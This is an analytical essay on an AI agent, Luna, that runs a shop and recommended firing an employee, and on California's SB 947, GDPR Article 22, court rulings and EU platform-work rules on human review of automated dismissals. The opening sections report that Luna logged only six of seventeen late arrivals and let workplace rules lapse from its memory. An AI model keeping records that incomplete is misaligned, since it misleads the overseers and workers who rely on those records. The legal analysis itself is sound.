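One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs explained that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent of this kind can keep only a limited amount of text in view and has to retrieve older documents when it needs them. Luna alone therefore determined how the shop dealt with lateness, and for weeks it did nothing.

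That inaction would matter to anyone judging the dismissal. Other employees said Luna had told staff not to worry too much about being late, according to *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a summary of a TIME report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A worker whose manager had said this could fairly object to being dismissed for lateness. The company would have to show that somebody had since told the worker otherwise.

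The accounts conflict on this point. The Next Web writes that Luna issued progressive warnings for months and arranged extra training, and Pandey's article also says Luna gave repeated warnings. TechFeed describes a manager that hardly ever objected. It cites an earlier report by Andon Labs on Luna and on Mona, the AI that runs the company's café in Stockholm. The two had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. 凤凰网 reports that members of the Andon Labs team had spoken formally to the employee in person several times. These accounts are mostly consistent if Luna sent mild reminders and people gave the formal warnings. In that case, people were already doing part of the manager's job before anyone mentioned dismissal.

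Andon Labs then intervened, telling Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." People had thus decided that something had to be done and which employee Luna should consider, and their wording hinted at the answer. Luna still proposed a milder step first, which TechFeed calls a verbal caution and 凤凰网 a more formal warning. Luna went through the employee's whole history and recommended dismissal only after the team replied that formal talks had already failed.

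Its reasons went beyond lateness. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna let the employee buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop with nobody else in it. The recommendation listed the lateness, the breach of spending rules, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative to dismissal.

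People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal in July. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought a person should do it in a conversation. In Barmann's account, Luna went through the termination process and informed the employee, though this may refer to the preparations and written messages.

### Who made the decision

Andon Labs presents this as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee, but concedes that "we had to remind her to act." Barmann suspects that people led Luna to the decision, and the sequence of events supports this. People chose the timing and the employee, supplied the evidence that changed Luna's proposal, and chose dismissal over a final warning. Luna provided the rule, an incomplete record and a recommendation.

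But the review may have been narrower than this suggests. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that the company would intervene if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that this one was neither. A reviewer who applies only that test will approve any legal and ethical recommendation, even one they would not have made themselves. If Luna had stuck to the two-week plan, reviewers applying the same test would presumably have let the employee stay. If so, Luna's recommendation decided the outcome, even though people had prompted it. Petersson also said that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier, so the reviewers had little reason to object.

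Andon Labs employed the worker, held the logs and could reverse the decision, so a court could treat the company as the decision-maker and hold it accountable without settling how much Luna had contributed. The company could also give reasons that the worker would understand. A court or other forum might still ask the company why nobody had applied the handbook for weeks and how it established the 11 late arrivals that Luna had not recorded.

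Questioning Luna would be less useful. The Star and TechFeed report that it was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, while The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* came out, the screen in the shop showed Claude Fable 5.2. Luna keeps its name and possibly its records when Andon Labs changes the underlying model, but a forum that asks it today why it recommended dismissal would be questioning a different system. That system can read the file and offer reasons, as a new manager could for a predecessor's decision.

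### The same case with other models

After the dismissal, Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven AI models. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering users, after someone on social media predicted that it would not fire anyone. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

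Each model was run only three times, and every run concerned the same employee, whose record was unusually bad. The runs show how readily a model endorses a dismissal when the question comes up, but not whether it would raise the matter unprompted, which Luna had not done. A higher dismissal rate does not mean better judgement, because there is no agreed right answer to compare the models with. The results do show that, on identical facts, the choice of model can determine whether a worker keeps the job. Andon Labs chose the model, so it has to answer for that choice even where it leaves the individual case to Luna.

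The search for a replacement gives better evidence that human review at the shop can change an outcome. Luna recommended hiring a candidate who had missed the first interview, as did every model in the replays, across all 21 runs. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the previous employee's conduct, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, but arranged a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, a condition Luna had not set. None succeeded, and the candidate did not get the job.

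### The view from the shop floor

The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires had worked part-time at the shop since it opened. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him. He said the colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make money. 凤凰网 reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found it "nauseating and disgusting" to have an AI manager.

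These reactions come from a handful of workers in an experiment, all of whom kept their jobs, so they cannot represent employees in general. The complaint about money is still relevant to accountability, because workers depend on a manager to keep the business going as well as to treat them fairly. If the shop closes, Luna loses nothing, while Andon Labs loses its investment and the staff may lose their jobs.

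### Which arrangement is common

Software that advises a human manager is probably the most common of the three arrangements for discipline and dismissal. Monitoring tools are widespread, tools that sanction workers are much less common, and managers who use such software mostly feel that it gives them more control over their decisions. Andon Market has a machine that proposes a dismissal for a person to approve, and any employer could copy this arrangement with current AI agents. The OECD survey does not show how many managers already approve their software's suggestions without examining them, and an outsider could not distinguish firms where this happens from firms where managers treat the suggestions as advice.

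Machines still appear to dismiss employees on their own only rarely. Amazon's system in Baltimore came close, depending on how supervisors used their override. The closest parallels outside ordinary employment are the account closures that Uber drivers have challenged under European rules.

Machines probably do make smaller decisions without a manager's approval. Firms buy software to allocate shifts and tasks largely so that managers need not approve each assignment, and these instruction tools are among the most widely adopted. Read literally, the 1979 rule forbids this too, which means many firms break it every day.

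The smaller decisions also affect the larger ones. Software may give a worker an early shift, record the arrival time, classify the excuse and add up the late arrivals before any manager considers dismissal. A rule that requires a human decision only at the end leaves all of that to the software, and the manager then judges the worker on a record the software produced.

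## California's 2026 law on automated discipline and dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) is a rule of this kind, because it requires a human only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 along with three other bills on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, so no court has interpreted it yet. For now, the enacted text, earlier drafts and committees' analyses are the best guide to what the act will require. All are in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an entry in a database of Californian legislation.

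### Which software the act covers

The act applies to automated decision systems, which it defines as computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. These processes must issue a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The definition therefore covers software that only advises a manager, including an AI agent like Luna that recommends a dismissal.

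The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, databases and tools that control who can log in. These exclusions make it unclear whether the act covers simple attendance software. A program that adds up points under a policy like Target's, and reports that a worker has reached 12, classifies that worker in a way that has serious consequences, but an employer could argue that it is only a calculator. If courts accept that argument, the crudest rules for dismissing people will be the most likely to fall outside the act.

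The definition may miss a case that legislators used to argue for the bill. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an early draft, retells a 2018 BBC report about a Mr Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. His former manager had been laid off without renewing Diallo's contract in the company's new computer system, so the system locked him out of everything he used, and he was escorted from the building. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay. The committee describes this as precisely what the bill was meant to address. Yet the system seems to have acted on a missing renewal, without scoring or classifying anyone, and much of what it did was control access.

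### Sole and primary reliance

The act's main duties depend on how much an employer relies on a system. An employer must not rely solely on a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the system plays a smaller part, the employer has no duty to review the output or to tell the employee about it.

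The act defines eight terms, but not "solely", "primarily" or "corroborate". The Assembly Judiciary Committee noticed some of this ambiguity in June. In an analysis that CalMatters reproduces, it reasoned that a human will always interpret a system's output before anything happens, unless the system can dismiss people automatically. On this view, the ban on sole reliance would not apply if one supervisor clicked "approve". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, makes a similar point in its title. Since machines rarely dismiss employees on their own, the ban will probably affect few employers.

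The meaning of "primarily" matters more, and the word has at least two plausible readings. Suppose software gives an employee a low score, and a manager dismisses them because of the score and two old complaints. A court could ask how much weight the manager gave the score, which is hard to establish and easy to misreport afterwards. Or it could ask whether the manager would have dismissed the employee without the score. On the second reading, many more dismissals would count as relying primarily on the software, because often nobody would have looked at the old complaints if the software had not flagged the employee.

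Until someone challenges a decision, the employer decides how to read the law. It has a reason to choose the narrower reading, because under it the company may not have to corroborate a dismissal or notify the employee if a manager records one further ground.

### Corroboration, notice and proof

A reviewer can corroborate a decision using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. Because the act joins these options with "or", on its face it never requires a reviewer to look beyond the system's own data. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal.

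The employer must not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. A senior manager who overrode the reviewer and used the output would be breaking the law.

When the employer announces a decision that relied primarily on a system, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose this reliance and confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

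The notice gives the worker more information than a dismissal letter signed by a manager usually does. But it arrives with the decision, and the contact need not be the reviewer or have any power to reverse the decision. The act provides no appeal and no right to have wrong data corrected.

The act is strictest with employers on the burden of proof. Once the other side shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This burden is sensible because the employer holds the logs and knows what its managers did. It also gives managers a reason to write down their grounds before they dismiss someone, since an employer without records would struggle to prove either point.

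The clause contains what looks like a drafting error. It applies once a system is shown to have made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Deactivation means closing a worker's account on an app, which the enacted text does not otherwise cover. Legislators added the clause in the same amendment that removed deactivation from the rest of the bill. The clause later mentions termination, and the Senate's final analysis treats it as covering termination, so a court will probably apply it to dismissals, though an employer's lawyer could still argue against this.

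Employees cannot sue under the act themselves, but they can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's wage and hour laws. The Commissioner may investigate, issue a citation or go to court. Public prosecutors can also bring cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and its deterrent effect depends largely on how often violations are discovered. In court, the Commissioner or prosecutor can also seek punitive damages, legal costs and an order to stop the practice.

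A union can agree to waive the act, but only explicitly and in a collective agreement that contains its own protection from algorithmic management. The act also does not apply where federal law or a federal contract for aircraft development, defence or space makes the use of a system reasonably necessary. Cities and counties can give employees stronger protection.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, had tried once before to pass such a law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required employers to tell workers about a system 30 days before first using it, keep a list of all their systems, and tell job applicants if software would help select them. It would also have covered contractors and banned employers from using customer ratings as the main input for decisions about workers. In CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025), the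 California Chamber of Commerce and allied groups objected that the bill regulated even low-risk software used by employers of every size.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes his objections that the notices would have burdened businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" without addressing actual misuse, and that the limit on customer ratings would have removed a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

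In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which left out the advance notices. The early draft was otherwise stricter than SB 7, as the table shows.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in March 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
| What triggers human review | Primary reliance | Any assistance from a system | Primary reliance |
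| Reviewer's task | Review the output and other relevant information, if any | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data |
| What workers can request | A copy of 12 months of their data | The same, plus the output and the supporting information | A description of their data |
| Who can enforce it | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors and workers | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |
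| Employer has to prove compliance | No | No | Yes, once the use of a system is shown |

Legislators removed these provisions in stages. By June, the bill required human review only when an employer relied primarily on the automated system, and workers could no longer sue. It also no longer limited the use of personal data to set pay or reliance on customer ratings. The largest changes came on 21 August, nine days before the Assembly vote. Legislators replaced the "independent investigation" with corroboration and expressly allowed the reviewer to use the system's own data. The bill no longer covered contractors or account deactivation, and it said the Labor Commissioner "may" enforce the act, where earlier versions had required enforcement. Workers also lost the right to learn who had made the software. The same amendment put the burden of proof on employers, the one important gain for workers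 that day.

Amendments also narrowed the rules on prediction. The March draft banned software that predicts how workers will behave and, separately, software that predicts they will exercise their legal rights. The enacted text forbids predicting that workers will exercise those rights only if the employer also takes adverse action against a worker for exercising them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups or locations where workers might organise. SB 947 does not stop an employer from buying such an index, but it forbids punishing workers on the basis of it.

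The Assembly passed the final version of SB 947 by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. Unlike SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, SB 947 prohibits the use of an output that failed review and changes the burden of proof. But it is weaker than SB 7 on the evidence a reviewer must consult. SB 7 required the reviewer to look at any other relevant information, while SB 947 allows the reviewer to ignore it.

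### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, defended SB 7 with the slogan "Bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025), which appeals more to respect than to accountability. The federation made a more practical case for SB 947, arguing that human oversight would prevent mistakes and abuse while leaving employers free to use the technology.

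To show that the problem is common, the federation cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers. According to the federation's summary, 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. If this is accurate, the ban on sole reliance would affect more employers than the few known cases suggest. But the summary covers pay rises as well as dismissals, so the share of managers who let AI dismiss people on its own could be much lower.

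The committee analyses on CalMatters also list three examples from McNerney: the dismissal of Mr Diallo, apps for temporary nursing work that set different pay for equally qualified nurses, and Uber Eats' suspension of a driver after a facial recognition system failed to work fairly across ethnic groups. The enacted law probably does not cover the nurses' pay, because that is neither discipline nor dismissal. It covers the driver only if the driver counts as an employee. The act defines "employ" broadly to include permitting someone to work, so some people whom companies call contractors may be able to claim its protection. The August amendments removed that protection for other contractors.

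Employers objected mainly to cost and litigation. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce warned that any misstep would lead to expensive lawsuits, even for the smallest businesses. The Judiciary Committee found this argument much weaker once workers had lost the right to sue, because it expected public enforcers to pursue only the most egregious cases. The coalition also argued that the bill would discourage the use of software that can reduce human bias. SB 947 lets employers keep using such software and even rely primarily on it, so this would be a fairer objection to a ban.

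The coalition's best objection concerned workplaces where supervisors cannot watch everyone. It argued that employers there could not use monitoring software for personnel decisions at all if they had to corroborate every output independently. This has some merit, since a night-shift worker's scanner log may be the only record of what the worker did. The August amendment met the objection by letting the reviewer return to that log, but it allowed this for every employer, including those with plenty of other evidence.

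Local governments complained that their unionised employees can already appeal against personnel decisions, and that a second procedure could cause confusion and duplicate work. The act's union waiver partly addresses this, but only where the union agrees to it.

### A low rate in the warehouse

Suppose a warehouse expects workers to pick 90 items an hour. Software reads the log from each worker's handheld scanner, divides the scans by the hours worked, and flags anyone below the target. One worker scans 3,120 items in a 40-hour week, a rate of 78 an hour, and the software recommends dismissal. A supervisor opens the same log, recalculates the rate, gets 78 again, and approves the dismissal.

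A faulty battery kept the worker's scanner offline for 7.5 hours that week. In the other 32.5 hours, the worker picked 96 items an hour and beat the target. The supervisor could have found the right log, checked the hours and divided correctly without discovering this. This kind of review finds mistakes in the calculation, which software seldom makes, but not mistakes in the record.

The decision may still comply with SB 947. The employer did not rely solely on the system, because a supervisor examined the case. The employer did rely primarily on the output, so a human had to corroborate the decision, and the scanner log is data that the system "used to produce" the output. The supervisor did not conclude that the output was incomplete or misleading, so nothing prevented its use. The employer can truthfully state in the notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

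A lawyer for the Labor Commissioner could argue for a stricter reading. In ordinary English, corroborating something means supporting it with further evidence, and checking the same log twice adds none. The act also requires the human to corroborate the *decision*. A log may support the figure of 78, but it can't show that the worker was slow, let alone that dismissal was the right response. Because the employer has to prove compliance, a court might also doubt a review that could not have revealed that the output was misleading.

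The Judiciary Committee read the June draft in roughly this way. It thought an employer would at least have to point to "some other piece of evidence" supporting the output. In the warehouse, the supervisor would then have to ask the worker about the low rate, check whether the scanner had worked, or compare the worker with others in the same aisle, any of which could have exposed the faulty battery.

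The drafting history counts against this reading. The June draft still required an independent investigation, but legislators later deleted that phrase and, in the same amendment, permitted use of the system's own data. A court that held this data is never enough would have to explain what the permission is for. The lenient reading is therefore more likely to prevail, at least where the data supports the decision. A court might be stricter with a supervisor who saw long gaps in the log and ignored them.

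Another California law may require a more careful review in warehouses anyway. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement explains that the law bars employers from punishing workers for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest periods or trips to the bathroom. A scanner log records that a worker stopped for 12 minutes, but not why. SB 947 forbids using a system to violate labour law, so an employer that never asks about such stops risks breaking both laws.

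On the lenient reading, SB 947 would change little about how this employer reaches its decision. The notice could still help afterwards, because a worker who learns that the dismissal was based on the scanner data may realise that the battery was to blame and call the contact person. But the act does not require the contact person to do anything about it.

### Other states and federal law

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that SB 947 would be the first law of its kind in the country. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes the bills it sponsored as the first in the nation. Both have an interest in making the claim, but the best-known laws elsewhere do not clearly contradict it.

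Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. The amendment does not require a person to make or check those decisions. Colorado's broad 2024 AI act came closer to requiring this, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. The original act let people appeal an adverse decision and have a human review it where technically feasible. That would give a dismissed worker something SB 947 lacks, but only after the machine had made its decision.

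From January 2027, California's privacy rules also require businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about employment. Businesses must let people opt out unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer or meet certain other conditions. SB 947 leaves these rules in force. Legislative analysts thought it unclear how the two would interact, but some employees may get both a human check before a dismissal and an appeal after it.

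Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing SB 947 would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The act's exemption for federal defence and aviation work removes one likely ground for a challenge. If a court struck down part of the act, a severability clause would preserve any parts that could operate without it.

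## European rules that require a human decision

A French law of January 1978, slightly earlier than the apparent date of the IBM page, barred authorities and companies from relying solely on an automated profile of a person to make decisions that involved assessing that person's conduct. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. It is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied across the EU since May 2018.

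Two newer laws take different approaches. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber, requires a human to make certain decisions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of certain systems, whatever they decide.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly has legal effects because it ends a contract. Rejecting a job applicant usually does not, but the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect.

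The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may leave such a decision to a machine if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because data protection authorities doubt that workers are free to refuse. The contract exception is more useful to them. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the authorities gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer would find it harder to argue that it needs software to decide dismissals because there are too many for people to handle.

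An employer that relies on consent or the contract exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human intervenes only if the person asks, and only after the machine has decided.

People can also request meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about someone refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must explain, in terms the person can follow, which of their data it used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough. For a worker, such an explanation comes close to the account that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

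The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely", which, read literally, would let an employer avoid the article by having someone click "approve". Under the 2018 guidelines, such approval is not enough, and a person with the authority and competence to change the decision must be involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) likewise defines an automated decision as one taken "without meaningful human involvement". But guidelines do not bind courts, and judges did not give the stricter reading real force until 2023.

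### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

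In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The judges were concerned that the borrower would otherwise get no explanation from either company. The lender made the final decision but could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, because formally it had decided nothing. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

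A company that scores job applicants for employers is in a similar position. If the employers rarely interview anyone with a low score, the scoring may count as the decision, even though a recruiter sends the rejections. The ruling's reach is less certain when a single employer runs the software and makes the final decision, since that employer can be asked about both.

The court did not specify how heavily a firm must rely on a score. The finding about banks suggests that how often people follow the machine could serve as evidence. It is not conclusive, but a regulator can measure it without establishing what each manager was thinking.

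### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers had to show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the role of humans in such a process in April 2023. Drivers in Britain and Portugal who worked through Uber or its competitor Ola brought the cases, with support from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had reached these decisions.

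Uber argued that its software only detected suspicious activity and that specialist staff then investigated. It said two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this description in 2021 and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its staff did much more than perform a symbolic act. Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, or shown that they had talked to the drivers before deciding. Having two people agree on each case is, on paper, a stricter procedure than California's SB 947 requires, but the court wanted to know whether those people could find a mistake and had tried to.

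The outcome depended on how much proof each court required from Uber. Both courts considered much the same procedure, but the lower court was satisfied with Uber's description of it, while the Court of Appeal wanted details that only Uber could supply. A driver could hardly have proved that two unknown employees had examined the case carelessly.

The Court of Appeal also applied Article 22 to decisions far less drastic than closing an account, including how software allocated rides and calculated fares, and the "fraud probability score" that Ola gave its drivers. A single ride is worth little, but a driver's income depends on thousands of such decisions. This reasoning could extend Article 22 to some of the scheduling and task allocation that firms now automate, though courts would have to decide case by case whether the effect on the worker was significant enough.

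The rulings mainly gave drivers a right to information about the decisions, and the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding it. The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

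The warehouse worker with the faulty scanner would have a good argument under the Amsterdam rulings. The supervisor only repeated the software's calculation and never spoke to the worker, so a court that followed those rulings would probably see the review as symbolic and the dismissal as automated. But courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow them. Only the SCHUFA ruling, which covers the quality of a review in less detail, is authoritative throughout the EU.

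### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier to justify. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would have changed Article 22 in two ways.

The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised this as a move away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The two wordings are logically equivalent, but courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the exceptions became ordinary conditions for a permission.

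The other change concerns the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary for a contract if the organisation could achieve the same goal by less intrusive means. A warehouse with ten dismissals a year could easily have a manager decide them, so it would struggle to show that it needed a machine. The Commission's proposal would make the exception available even if a person could have taken the decision, though the employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract.

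Member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. In April, the Council confirmed in its *Explanatory Note* (2026) that its compromise kept the prohibition and still framed it as a right.

The compromise nevertheless eased the contract exception. Under its recital 38, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the law, an automated decision can be necessary even if another kind of decision is possible. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) likewise states that the fact that a human could take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. The draft recital also discusses choosing the less intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but this does not help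 a worker who wants a person to decide.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that in February. Neither Rudl nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions Article 22 among the main points of the October agreement. For now, the existing article and the courts' interpretation of it apply.

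### The British change

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. In most cases, organisations may now make significant decisions by machine alone without relying on one of the old exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

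In Britain, an organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties are close to the safeguards in the EU's Article 22. But the EU's safeguards apply when an organisation relies on an exception to the article's restriction on automated decisions, while Britain generally allows such decisions if the organisation meets these duties.

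In the warehouse example, a British employer could therefore let the software dismiss the slow worker without breaking this law. The worker could then demand that a person review the case and could mention the faulty battery, but only after losing the job. Unfair dismissal law could still give the employer a reason to investigate first.

The Act is clearer than the GDPR about token human review. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an employer cannot avoid the safeguards just by having someone sign the decision. However, the government can make this test stricter or more lenient by specifying in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

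### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. The duty depends on the decision's effect on the worker, not on how much a machine contributed, so a platform cannot escape it by getting the worker's consent or arguing that automation is necessary.

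This protection also covers self-employed people, whereas SB 947 covers only employees. This matters because platforms treat most of their workers as freelancers, and the Commission estimates that one in five is wrongly classified, as Simet and Bacciarelli report. A courier can challenge an account closure without first establishing that they are an employee. The directive separately requires states to presume that someone is an employee if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

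Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the effects of their automated systems, and must evaluate those effects at least every two years, involving workers' representatives. The overseers need the competence, training and authority to do this work and to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so.

This protection addresses a weakness in rules that require only a human reviewer. Suppose one reviewer at a delivery company overrides one in five of the software's proposed suspensions, while a colleague overrides one in a hundred. The company may regard the first reviewer as slow or too lenient. Without protection, that reviewer has a reason to approve more suspensions, even when the evidence is poor.

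The requirements of competence and protection apply to the people who oversee the systems, but the provision about suspending or terminating an account requires only "a human being". A platform could therefore argue that a poorly trained call centre employee may take these decisions, while a small expert team evaluates the system every two years. A court could reject this argument by reading the provisions together or by following the Amsterdam rulings, but the text does not rule it out.

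The directive is more precise about what happens after the decision. Suppose an app flags a courier for fraud because the courier often leaves the suggested route, and an employee suspends the account. The courier must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and can discuss them with a contact person who has the authority the role requires. If the courier then requests a review and explains that a bridge on the route is closed, the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it, normally within two weeks of deciding that it did, or compensate the courier if correction is impossible. SB 947 gives a dismissed employee a contact but no such procedure.

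These steps could matter to many workers. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and comes from outside the EU, but it suggests why a human decision before suspension is better than an appeal afterwards, since a courier who is cleared after two weeks has still lost that income.

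Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that the directive also bans platforms from processing certain data, including data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Platforms may not process data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union, and human review does not make either use lawful.

### Four states met the deadline

EU members had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Four of the 27 met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász takes this count from Stawiska's EUobserver article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), which also reports unions' warnings that other governments plan to weaken existing labour law. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three of these countries, all but Lithuania.

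Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, France was drafting its law and expected to be late, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

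A missed deadline matters more for a directive than for a regulation such as the GDPR, because a regulation applies directly to companies. A directive requires states to change their laws, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until the state has done so. If a machine closes a courier's account in Tallinn, the courier can therefore rely on Estonia's new law. A courier in Berlin still has to rely on Article 22 and existing German law, and argue about whether the decision was solely automated. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot create the procedures that are missing from it.

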